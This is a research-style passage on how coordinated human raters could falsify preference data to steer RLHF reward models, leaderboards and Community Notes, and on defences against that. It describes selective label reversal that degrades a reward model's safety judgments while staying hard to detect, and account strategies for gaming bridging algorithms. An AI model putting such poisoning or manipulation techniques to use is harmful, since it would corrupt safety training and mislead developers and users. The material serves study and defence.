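When scores are close, removing a few votes can also change the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two changed which model ranked first. In MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, it took 92 of 3,355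 votes, or 2.7%.

In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry model gives such results a low probability, so they strongly affect the fit, and removing one has nearly the same effect as reversing it. A rater coalition could hardly count on finding votes like these. The researchers found them by searching the complete data afterward, but raters answer before anyone knows which votes will matter.

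Min and colleagues, like Fleisig and colleagues in their leaderboard study, measure changes to a ranking, not to a trained policy, and a ranking can change when scores barely move. Min and colleagues' manipulators add votes and can often recognise the models, whereas a coalition of raters mostly replaces honest answers with false ones. Replacing an answer changes the fit more than adding one does, about twice as much when the two outputs are evenly matched.

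### Reversing a reward model's labels

Experiments on reward models show that the effect of false answers depends heavily on which answers are false. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, most of them related to safety. They then reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels and retrained the models. In one condition, they chose the labels at random. In another, they used a trained reward model's internal features to find the comparisons that most strongly favoured safe behaviour.

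The table shows the models' scores on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Labels reversed | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, random | 92.3 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| 1 billion parameters, selected | 92.3 | 83.1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, random | 94.9 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
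| 3 billion parameters, selected | 94.9 | 86.9 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 |

Reversing about 500 selected labels did far more damage than reversing about 5,100 random ones. The selected changes were also harder to notice on other tests. With 5% of labels reversed, the smaller model's score on ordinary conversation rose slightly from 89.4 to 91.3 when the labels were selected, but fell to 84.1 when they were random.

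A coalition can do at most as much as someone who can reverse any label in the data, because real raters answer only the items they are given. If a coalition makes up 5% of raters and developers assign items at random, its members answer about 5,100 of the 102,000 comparisons but see only about 26 of the 510 that matter most for safety. They could still misreport on the 510 of their own comparisons that matter most, which would come from roughly the top 10% of the whole dataset instead of the top 0.5%. The effect would therefore probably fall between the results for reversing random labels and those for reversing selected ones.

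The experiment also tries to make the reward model worse at recognising unsafe answers, a goal few raters would share. A coalition with an ordinary goal, such as shorter answers, might find relevant comparisons throughout the data. It would have more opportunities to misreport, but it would also face a larger number of honest ratings on the same issue.

### Guarantees for partly false data

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) bounds a policy's shortfall, meaning how much less true reward it earns than the best policy, when some of the training data are false. The paper assumes an attacker can inspect all n comparisons and change up to a share ε of them in any way, including the outputs as well as the answers. The honest answers follow the Bradley–Terry model under one true reward function, a weighted sum of d features.

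The method first fits the reward model to the share 1 − ε of comparisons that the model can explain best. Because the best set of comparisons depends on the fitted weights, it alternates between choosing the comparisons and refitting the weights. When the comparisons cover only some directions well, it also chooses the policy pessimistically, as the Pessimistic Median of MLEs does.

The guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible differences in features:

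- If they cover every direction, the shortfall is almost proportional to ε.
- If they cover the directions that matter for the policy used as a benchmark, the bound is proportional to ε^(1/4) when ε is small.
- With a further condition on coverage, the bound improves to √ε.

Cutting the share of false comparisons to one sixteenth of its original level therefore reduces the bound by a factor of nearly 16 in the best case and only 2 in the worst. These are upper limits for particular algorithms, so actual losses may be smaller. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that some loss is unavoidable when learners receive numerical rewards. Whatever the learning method, an attacker who changes a share ε of the rewards can force a shortfall proportional to dε in the worst case.

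The learning bounds allow some loss for any positive ε, because policies can change by small amounts. They therefore have no safe coalition size like the one in voting theory, where a coalition with 1% of the votes almost certainly changes nothing in an election with a 10-point lead.

Even with no false data, a learner that trains on n comparisons makes a sampling error of order 1/√n. Mandal and colleagues assume that n is large enough for the effect of false data to exceed this error. If ε is the fraction of comparisons that are false, their strongest result requires n to be at least of order 1/ε², which means the number of false comparisons, εn, must be at least of order √n. With 10,000 comparisons, 100 false ones are 1% of the data, and with a million comparisons, 1,000 false ones are 0.1%. The effect of a coalition that supplies only √n answers shrinks as the data grow, but a coalition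 that supplies a fixed share can cause a loss that more data will not remove.

The conditions are hard to meet for a model with many features. The strongest result requires the comparisons to vary in every direction by an amount at least proportional to ε. Since the features have bounded size, the total variation is limited and must be divided among all d directions. If each answer counts as a single decision, the conditions can hold only when ε is at most 0.8/d. That allows 8% false data with ten features but only 0.08% with 1,000, far below the 9% coalition in the earlier calculation. Mandal and colleagues run their simulations in a simple grid world and leave tests on large language models to future work.

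The guarantee also depends on RLHF's usual assumption of one true reward function. When raters honestly disagree, the theorem does not define which policy is best. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow several parties with different preferences, each of whom labels every comparison. But they measure corruption by the share of comparisons an attacker has altered. A single party who misreported on every comparison would therefore count as corrupting all the data, even if the other parties labeled honestly.

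## Whether members keep to an agreement to misreport

Even a large enough coalition needs its members to give the answers they agreed on. Raters usually answer alone, and no court would enforce their agreement. If the training method is strategyproof, honesty is each member's best reply whatever the others report. A member therefore never loses by answering honestly instead, even when the others lie as agreed, and often gains.

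### The temptation to break a vote trade

The table shows the choices facing raters A and B, who traded support for citations and worked examples under the median rule. A rater breaks the deal by reporting honestly. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 1, 1 | −5, 5 |
| A breaks the deal | 5, −5 | −1, −1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 4 more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, but if both break it, each gets −1 instead of the 1 they would each get if both kept it.

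Averaging the votes instead of taking a median divides every number in the table by three, so the dilemma remains. As the number of raters grows, the benefit of the trade and the further gain from breaking it both shrink, but the further gain stays twice as large as the benefit.

### Which agreements are self-enforcing

A set of choices is a strong Nash equilibrium if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their choices together while everyone else's stay the same. A rule is weakly group strategyproof exactly when honest reporting is always a strong Nash equilibrium. The median rule fails this standard because A and B can both gain by trading. But their trade counts against the rule even though each of them would want to break the agreement.

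Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, is meant for people who can talk freely but cannot make binding promises. It considers only joint departures that are self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition can gain from a further departure that is itself self-enforcing. The definition starts with one person, whose choice is self-enforcing if it is a best reply, and builds up to larger groups. A pair's agreement is self-enforcing only if neither partner can gain by changing their own report, so the trade between A and B is not self-enforcing.

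Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, proved that honesty is a coalition-proof equilibrium under every rule that applies a generalized median separately on each dimension. The result requires that the possible outcomes form a finite grid and that each voter ranks them all without ties. Each voter must also prefer one outcome to another whenever the first lies on a shortest city-block route from the voter's favorite outcome to the second. The median rule for raters meets these conditions if data are plentiful, features can vary independently and no rater is indifferent between two policies.

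The proof identifies members who would gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose a joint misreport that every member prefers has raised the outcome on one dimension. Only members whose true peaks are no higher than the honest outcome, but who reported peaks above it, can have caused this. Some of them would gain by returning to their true peaks on that dimension. Peleg and Sudhölter take the smallest group that would gain in this way and show that its members also gain by reporting honestly on every dimension, and that honesty is then stable among them. Since every member of the coalition prefers the misreport to full honesty, this group must be only part of the coalition, and that part has a credible reason to leave.

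Sometimes a member gains by breaking an agreement only if another member breaks it too. In an example from the same paper, three voters decide three proposals by majority. Each voter values a different proposal at 4 and the other two at −1 and −2. If all three vote honestly, every proposal fails and each voter gets 0. If they agree to vote for every proposal, each gets 1, and no single voter gains by breaking the agreement, because the other two votes still pass every proposal. But voters 1 and 2 both value the third proposal at −2. If both vote against it, it fails, and their payoffs rise from 1 to 3.

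Payments can make collusion more stable, because two colluders under VCG, unlike vote traders, do not need to trust each other. In the earlier VCG example, A and B each claim that outcome x is worth 40 to them when it is really worth 10, and neither pays anything. If A honestly claims 10 instead, x still wins and she still pays nothing, so she gains nothing by breaking the deal, although B would then have to pay 20. Peleg and Sudhölter cite an earlier proof by Peleg that this kind of payment rule, also known as the pivotal mechanism, is not coalition-proof.

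### What could make a deal hold

A and B might keep their deal if they rate for many rounds and each refuses to trade again after a betrayal. By breaking the deal once, A gains 4 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability p, she can expect p/(1 − p) later rounds, so she does at least as well by keeping the deal when p is at least 2/3. This assumes that B notices at once. If A could break the deal for four rounds before B found out, p would have to be at least 90%.

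Noticing a betrayal is the difficult part, because B cannot normally see A's answers, and in a large group he could not tell from the finished model whether she had voted as promised. Members could show each other their screens or share screenshots, which would make breaking the agreement riskier but also create evidence of it.

A common employer could hold raters to an agreement to misreport if it could read their answers and dismiss those who ignored instructions. The coalition would then depend more on orders than on trust. But employers can also dismiss raters for misconduct. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their rating work. Their misconduct was different from coordinated misreporting, but the dismissals show that raters who break the rules risk their income.

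A shared cause can lead members to value each other's payoffs. If A valued each unit of B's payoff at two thirds of a unit of her own or more, she would have no reason to break the deal. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's observation that small, homogeneous groups cooperate more easily when they can punish members. Vote traders are unlikely to be so homogeneous, because they can trade only if their priorities differ.

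### Free-riding and overshooting

Members who all want the same thing have no reason to betray one another in this way. But under a strategyproof rule they also gain nothing from a joint misreport, because if they switched to false reports one at a time, no switch would help any of them. Like-minded coalitions therefore matter mainly under manipulable methods such as pooled training.

In the example of 100 raters and three outputs, every supporter of b benefits when the policy produces b more often, whether or not they misreported. If misreporting takes effort or risks dismissal, each would rather leave it to the others, a problem known as free-riding. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea of free-riding to the social scientist Mancur Olson and notes that the problem also affects groups that try to steer machine learning models.

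The incentive to misreport depends on how many others do it. With β = 0.1, the first rater to misreport lowers a's share of the policy's outputs by half a percentage point, the 21st by about four points, and the 40th by less than one. If misreporting is worth the trouble only when it moves the share by at least two points, nobody would start alone, but someone who knew that twenty others had already misreported would join them. Once b was far ahead, the remaining supporters would not join.

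Misreporting can also backfire on a group with the same preferences if too many or too few members take part. Slinko and White, in *Non-dictatorial Social Choice Rules Are Safely Manipulable*, study a voter who publicly calls on people with the same preferences to cast a particular false ballot, without knowing how many will do so. Overshooting occurs if some number of followers would improve the result for them but a larger number would make it worse than honest voting. Undershooting occurs if a smaller number would make it worse. A strategic vote is safe if it can improve the result and can neither overshoot nor undershoot.

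In one of their examples, a Borda election with 94 voters, honest ballots give A 96 points, B 99 and C 87, so B wins. Seventeen voters rank A over B over C. If between four and eight of them falsely rank C above B, their favorite, A, wins. If ten or more do so, C wins, which is their worst result. Another fifteen voters rank A over C over B and can misreport safely. If at least thirteen of them put C first, C wins instead of B. If fewer do so, the result is no worse for them than under honest voting, because they already rank B last.

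Slinko and White prove there, and again in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2014), that safe strategic votes exist in some situation under every non-dictatorial rule that picks one winner from three or more options and lets any of them win. Uncertainty about how many people will join in can therefore deter some misreports but not all. A public call to misreport also requires much less private communication than a coalition that gives each member separate instructions.

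Overshooting can also occur in pooled training. Suppose β = 1 in the 100-rater example, and b's supporters value b at 1, a at 0.55 and c at 0. Their expected payoff is 0.730 if all report honestly, 0.734 if twenty of them misreport, and 0.721 if all forty do. When too many misreport, the harm from making c more likely outweighs the benefit from making b more likely.

### Coordinated data in other learning systems

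Researchers study a related kind of coordination called algorithmic collective action. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023), a share α of a platform's users agree to change their data before a firm trains on everyone's. They might aim to make a classifier assign a chosen label to any document that contains a certain signal, such as an unusual character. The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a given success rate.

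If members can change both their documents and the labels, and the classifier is optimal for the data it receives, the success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary documents that already contain the signal. Among documents with the signal, Δ is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the chosen label. If one ordinary document in 10,000 contains the signal, a group making up 0.1% of users succeeds at least 90% of the time, even when Δ is 1. The group can be this small because very little honest data contains the signal.

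Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each résumé with skills. Groups that changed both text and labels had nearly perfect success with fewer than 100 altered résumés, while groups that changed only the text needed a few hundred.

A second group can undo much of this success. Karan and colleagues had two groups insert different characters into their résumés, each aiming for a different job label. In one test, success rates that were nearly 100% when a group acted alone could fall to about 25% when both acted. The model's tokenizer, which converts text into units the model can process, treated the two unfamiliar characters as identical, so the groups attached conflicting labels to the same signal. With another pair of characters, the second group sometimes helped the first. Rater coalitions might similarly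 interfere with each other if a reward model represents their separate concerns with the same features.

The same paper simulated groups of users who changed their film ratings to promote or demote certain films in a recommender system. A group promoting some films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even when the groups had very different tastes. A group's success depended more on its size than on how similar its members were.

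In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues proved lower bounds on a group's success when any number of groups try to influence the same classifier. A group's guarantee is weaker when other groups' data often contain its signal and those groups want different labels. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), Battiloro and colleagues gave bounds that a group can calculate with limited knowledge of the others, and tested them on synthetic and US Census data.

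Members' mistakes can hurt a group as much as rival groups do. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) studied résumé writers who used the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places. In some settings, these errors cut the success rate from 100% to just under 60%. A group making up 0.5% of users, with 40% of its members making errors, did worse than a group half its size with 10% making errors. The larger group still had more members who followed the plan correctly (0.3% of all users, compared with 0.225%), so the faulty résumés must have hurt the group's chances rather than merely failing to help.

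The film experiments concern a recommender and the other results concern classifiers. None concerns comparisons used to train a reward model. Raters also have less freedom than these groups. They choose between outputs but do not normally write them, so they cannot plant a rare signal. The problem A and B face does not arise in the résumé experiments, because adding a harmless character is not against any member's interests.

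### Evidence from paid raters

There appears to be no documented case of paid raters of AI outputs agreeing on false answers to steer a model. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of online work.

Crowd workers have ways to reach one another. Vaughan's *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* describes a survey in which more than 10,000 crowd workers reported their contacts with other workers. Many seemed independent, but the rest formed a substantial network. Gray, Suri and colleagues found in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* that workers helped each other handle administration and find well-paid tasks and reputable employers.

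Some people who train AI also organise openly. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns against poor treatment of data workers. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes similar complaints in the United States, including low wages, unpaid training and time pressure. Members of these groups share interests and can communicate with each other, but their campaigns concern working conditions, not what the models should output.

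*Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) found collusion among people who rated products. Of 123 participants in a survey for a large e-commerce company, 36 later admitted colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven people. One member of each group did the rating, and the others copied the answers with small changes. The sample overstates how common collusion is, because the researchers had data mainly from surveys with known collusion.

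These raters wanted to save work and did not care about the results. Their agreements were easier to keep than a vote trade, since a member who stopped copying would only have had more work to do. Copying can still distort the results by counting one person's opinion several times. In an excerpt from the data, three colluders all gave a product 5, while two independent raters gave it 2 and 3. The average was 4.0, but counting the colluders as one person would have made it 3.3.

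Ghita (2023), in *Do mturkers collude in interactive online experiments?*, tested how often workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk share information when doing so would earn them money. He found no evidence of collusion in experiments designed like most online ones, but about 3% of workers colluded when the reward was unusually high. Raters who want to change a model's behaviour would normally receive no such payment, and each would get only a small part of the benefit of the change.

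The lack of known cases among AI raters is only weak evidence that none exist, because a successful coalition's answers can look like honest disagreement and its members would have good reason to keep quiet.

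## Limiting the influence of coordinated raters

A training method that fails group strategyproofness may still leave a coalition little to gain from misreporting. Designers have tried capping the influence of groups and individuals, discounting agreement among similar raters, and controlling who rates what. These methods protect against some coalitions better than others, and all of them have drawbacks for honest raters.

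### Giving each group its share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each group of raters as a single player. In their model, every rater has a strict ranking of the possible outputs, and raters with the same favourite form a group. Each group wants the policy to produce its favourite as often as possible. Under population-proportional alignment, the policy should produce each favourite roughly in proportion to the number of raters who favour it.

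Pairwise comparisons do not reveal how large the groups are, but they do set limits. If 30% of raters favour output a, then a must win at least 30% of its comparisons with every other output. The lowest of a's win rates, u(a), is therefore an upper limit on its group's share. The method makes each output's probability proportional to this limit:

π(a) = u(a) / Σ u(c), summed over all outputs c.

In the example of 100 raters and three outputs, each output's lowest win rate is 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0 for c, so the policy produces a 60% of the time and b 40%. If b's forty supporters falsely place a last, a still wins 60% of its comparisons with c, so the policy does not change. Under pooled training with β = 0.1, the same misreport raised b's share from 1.7% to 95.5%.

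Other misreports do work. Suppose 30% of raters rank a over b over c, 45% rank b over a over c, and 25% rank c over a over b. Honest reports give a, b and c probabilities of 44%, 36% and 20%. If b's supporters rank a last, b's probability rises to 45%, while a's falls to 30% and c's rises to 25%.

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of gain. If a group makes up a share w of raters and its favourite's lowest honest win rate is u, no misreport by that group can raise its favourite's probability above

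u / (u + 1 − w), which is never more than (1 + w)/2.

The group cannot raise u, because its members already rank their favourite first. It can lower the rivals' lowest win rates, but each rival's supporters still rank it first, so these rates add up to at least 1 − w. In the last example the limit is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55), or 45%, which the misreport reaches. The simpler limit is often loose. For a 10% group it is 55%, while the tighter limit is only 10% if everyone outside the group prefers the same rival to the group's favourite.

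The result assumes that a group cares only about its favourite. In the last example, the misreport also makes c, the option b's supporters like least, more likely. If they value b at 1 and c at 0, they gain from misreporting only if they value a at less than about 0.64.

The tighter limit also applies only when a single group misreports. Suppose a, b and c each have a third of the raters as supporters. Supporters of a and b all rank c second, and c's supporters split evenly between a and b for second place. Honest reports give a and b 25% each. If only a's supporters place c last, a rises to 29%. If b's supporters also place c last, a and b each get 37.5%, above the 33% limit for either group acting alone. Kim and colleagues show that the (1 + w)/2 limit still holds when every group misreports, as long as each keeps its true favourite first. Raters who trade votes across prompts would break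 that condition, because each puts a partner's favourite first on some prompts.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group could raise its favourite's probability by 0.061 on average under standard RLHF, but by only 0.0009 under a version of the new method that leans slightly towards popular films. However, the new method produces less popular outputs. With its purely proportional version, the chosen film would beat a randomly drawn one in 60% of comparisons, against 78% under RLHF. The drop was much smaller when the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on general prompts, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the raters. In that test, the new method's win rate against the starting model was less than one percentage point below that of direct preference optimisation.

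### The geometric median

When each rater reports a list of weights, a developer can limit individual influence by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. In effect, each rater pulls this point towards their own report with equal force, however far away the report is, and the pulls balance at the median. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

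*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes the geometric median as "one voter, one vote with a unit force", meaning that each rater pulls the result toward their own report with equal strength. A colluding minority cannot drag the result arbitrarily far, because far from the honest reports, the honest raters all pull back in nearly the same direction and outnumber the coalition. Small coalitions can move it only slightly. For example, if honest reports follow a round bell curve in two dimensions, a coalition 1% as large as the honest group can move the result by at most about 0.016 standard deviations.

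Raters can still gain by misreporting, alone or together. In the earlier example, Ann, Ben and Carol have ideals (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The table shows how far the outcome is from Ann's ideal for this example.

| Rule | All honest | Ann misreports alone | Ann and Ben misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| Geometric median | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.707 |

The geometric median gives Ann and Ben part of their compromise without any misreport, so they gain less from colluding. But Ann can now gain slightly on her own by reporting (1, 0.15), which she could not do under the coordinate-wise median.

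A lone rater usually gains little by misreporting, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed limit covers every case. For any factor, some arrangement of reports lets one rater reduce their distance from the outcome by more than that factor. They also prove a limit that holds with high probability in large groups. If the other reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, a rater who reports honestly ends up at most about 1 + α times as far from the outcome as they would with their best misreport.

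The size of α depends on how polarised the raters are. When reports are spread out along one dimension, they hold the geometric median in place only weakly along it, and a rater can gain by exaggerating on that dimension. If the strongest hold in any direction is Λ times the weakest, α is at least

(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1.

This is 0 when Λ is 1, 0.25 when Λ is 4 and about 4 when Λ is 100. The researchers warn of a vicious cycle in which strategic raters exaggerate on the most divisive dimension, which makes it more divisive and gives others more reason to exaggerate too.

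A coalition whose members all want the same point acts like one rater with more influence. El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated 5,000 such raters among 500,000 others, and the coalition gained more as the other reports became more polarised. The researchers picked a target that was especially easy to exploit, so the simulation does not show typical gains. Shrinking the polarised dimensions before taking the median can reduce the incentive to misreport, but the researchers leave open whether the right amount of shrinking always exists and how to find it.

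They conclude that the coordinate-wise median generally resists misreporting better than the geometric median. But it can return a point that makes no sense as a compromise. If three people divide a budget and each wants to spend all of it on a different project, the coordinate-wise median gives every project nothing, while the geometric median gives each a third.

Both medians also change how much influence each rater has. In pooled training, someone who answers 1,000 comparisons supplies a hundred times as much data as someone who answers ten. A median of raters' estimated weights counts each rater equally. This limits the influence of a small group of very active raters, but it also gives a poor estimate based on ten answers as much influence as a good one.

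### Rewarding agreement across divides

Bridging rules discount agreement among people who usually agree. The simplest version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. If 90% of one group and 20% of another approve, the score is 20%. A coalition in the first group cannot raise that score, however many members it has.

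The best-studied bridging rule belongs to Community Notes, a system on the social network X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the need for support from both political camps as a way to stop one group from capturing the system. The algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

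Here μ is a constant, i(u) is how generously the user rates, and f(u) and f(n) place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm learns from the ratings. The remaining term, i(n), measures support that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. The basic rule publishes a note if i(n) is at least 0.40 and the note's viewpoint is not too extreme.

With users' positions fixed, the algorithm fits a straight line to ratings plotted against viewpoint, and i(n) depends on the line's height at the centre. Suppose 900 raters at −0.5 all find a note helpful, while only 20% of 100 raters at 0.5 do. Overall approval is 92%, but the line's height at the centre is 60%, ignoring the algorithm's penalties on large values. Another thousand supporters at −0.5 would leave the height at the centre at 60%.

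Bridging therefore protects best against like-minded coalitions that want to promote something. It gives them more power to block, because withdrawing support on one side is enough to lower a score. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes that leaned one way and rated everything else honestly. When these coordinated raters made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed nearly all the helpful notes they targeted and hardly affected the others. If raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a coordinated group of as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

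The rule also does little to stop coalitions that span both camps. Two raters with opposite politics who trade support for each other's notes produce the cross-camp agreement that bridging rewards. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar strategy using accounts under one person's control. The accounts first rate many old notes so that the algorithm places them at different points on the viewpoint scale, then all rate the target note as helpful. On past data from X, this could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. The calculation covers only the core algorithm, not X's other safeguards. Genuine raters from opposing camps would not need to build false histories first.

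Some ratings also have the opposite of their intended effect. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) points out that a "helpful" rating from someone who shares a note's viewpoint can lower the note's score. Selvam and colleagues show that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise it. If moderate raters on one side all like a note and a more extreme rater on the same side dislikes it, the fitted line tilts upwards towards the centre. So even a lone rater may have reason to misreport. *Bridging Systems* (2023) lists as an open question which bridging measures best resist strategic manipulation.

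The protection against coordinated raters also delays notes that honest raters find helpful and keeps some from being published. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Part of the delay comes from a penalty that, by Laprevotte's calculation, has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. To be published, a note with ten ratings must average 0.76 after adjustment for raters' generosity and viewpoint, while one with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. The penalty prevents a coordinated group from publishing a note with just a few ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm usually left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest.

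Laprevotte proposes a rule that publishes a note if its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of several notes X has already published. The rule considers each side's ratings separately and caps the weight of each rating. If raters' estimated positions stay fixed, extra support can never stop a note from being published. A note must also be able to withstand one more opposing rating of maximum weight, and the designer can require it to withstand more. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75% of the notes X had published and 35,945 that X had not. The guarantee limits attempts to suppress notes but not attempts to promote them.

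### Who rates what

Bridging is easier to manipulate when raters choose what they rate, as they can on Community Notes. X therefore also asks selected contributors to rate particular notes. It recalculates a note's score from those ratings alone and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if each account has a 1% chance of being selected, a group would need about 1,000 accounts, instead of ten, to get ten selected accounts to rate a note.

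Random assignment has the same effect on a coalition of real raters. Suppose 1,000 raters answer ten comparisons each, and 300 of the 10,000 comparisons concern medicines. A coalition of 20 people gives 200 answers. If its members can choose their comparisons, they can supply 200 of the 300 answers about medicines, but under random assignment they supply about six. Random assignment also prevents them from promising each other votes on particular items. It helps much less against a coalition with a general aim, such as making the AI's responses shorter.

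If developers do not assign comparisons at random, whoever assigns them can influence the model without anyone lying. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. Assigning health to Alice and politics to Bob, rather than the reverse, makes "unsafe" judgments more likely on both topics, even though each rater still does one task and each answer still has one judge.

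Liu and colleagues tested this with existing ratings. A simulated organiser used people's past judgments to predict how they would rate new items, then chose who would rate which items to push ratings up or down. The organiser could not see the new ratings in advance, and could not change how many items each person rated, how many people rated each item, or any demographic quotas. Each model learned only from the honest ratings of the people assigned.

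In one dataset, 48 people rated how hazardous road scenes looked. Each model trained on 864 ratings, with three people per scene. Compared with assignments that ignored past judgments, steering assignments upwards raised an image model's average score on new scenes by 3.6 points out of 100, and steering them downwards lowered it by 3.5. The share of scenes that the model marked as highly hazardous rose by 12 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9 with downward steering.

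Results were less consistent for language models that judged the safety of chatbot responses. Upward steering increased the share of responses marked unsafe by 63 percentage points in one test and by 5 to 9 points in three others. The uncertainty interval for one of those three included zero.

The organiser's power came from knowing which people react strongly to which content. The gap between the upward and downward road models was 2.3 points with 16 past ratings per person and 7.0 points with 288. When the researchers kept each person's past deviations from the predicted ratings but shuffled which scenes they belonged to, the gap disappeared.

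A fixed public rule can limit this power. Using a rule that ignored past judgments for half of the assignments, without changing the number of ratings, reduced the gap from 7.0 to 2.8 points for one image model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another. Requiring each person to rate a set number of scenes from each group of similar content also reduced the gap, but an equivalent rule for chatbot responses had no clear benefit. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors examine how an organisation assigns items and what information it uses, as well as how much each person contributes.

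They also construct an extreme case with 27 people, three options and one ranking of those options. For each pair, 15 people agree with the ranking and 12 disagree. If each person answers only one comparison, someone who knows their preferences can assign the comparisons so that every pair gets nine honest answers, six of them against the ranking. A coalition that controls assignment could therefore get the result it wants without misreporting, or place its members where their false answers matter most.

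Random assignment also has a drawback, because it prevents an organisation from sending medical questions to doctors, for example, unless it first defines a pool of qualified raters and draws from that.

### Honest blocs that look like coalitions

A group of honest raters who share an opinion can produce the same data as a coalition pretending to hold it. Truong and colleagues used simulated raters partly because measuring manipulation on a real platform requires knowing what raters intend.

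Pooled comparisons may not even reveal which opinions raters claim to hold. Kim and colleagues describe two populations with identical win rates. In the first, one third ranks a over b over c, one third ranks b over a over c, and one third ranks c over a over b. In the second, two thirds rank a over b over c and one third ranks c over b over a. Option b is the favourite of a third of the first population but of nobody in the second.

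A rule that discounts agreement can give too little weight to people who agree for good reason. For example, low-income students may all prefer college advice that mentions Pell Grants because they need the information, but a bridging rule would treat their support as the view of one group. Under max-min agreement, a small group that objects can also override a large majority, whether or not the objection is sincere.

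One approach is to limit every bloc's influence without trying to judge its motives. Population-proportional alignment does this, as does the geometric median, in which each rater pulls on the result with equal strength. An honest minority keeps some influence, and a coalition that imitates a bloc faces the same limits as a real one. This approach seems best for questions of taste, although it does not prevent deals between blocs.

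Another way to limit a coalition's influence is to sample raters at random. An honest bloc should make up about its true share of a random sample, while a coalition that has gathered around one item should make up a smaller share of the sample than of the people who chose to rate that item. X's check on selected contributors works this way, so it penalises over-representation rather than agreement. Coalition members in the sample still count, but only in proportion to their numbers.

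Detection can help when a coalition is careless. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in unusual ways. Unusually little noise in the answers could be another clue. If like-minded honest raters each choose one output 60% of the time in a close comparison, ten of them will all choose it only 0.6% of the time, while ten people instructed to choose it will do so every time. But like-minded people with firm opinions also agree every time, and a careful coalition can add noise. If its members draw their answers from the Bradley–Terry probabilities under a false reward function, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition of misreporting, no statistical test can distinguish them from honest raters with that reward function.

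The case for discounting agreement also depends on what people are rating. Ten people who judge a factual claim after reading the same article may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with separate sources. This justifies a discount even if all ten are honest, and it suits Community Notes, where many ratings concern accuracy. The argument does not apply to preferences, because if ten people want shorter answers for the same reason, shorter answers would still serve all ten better.

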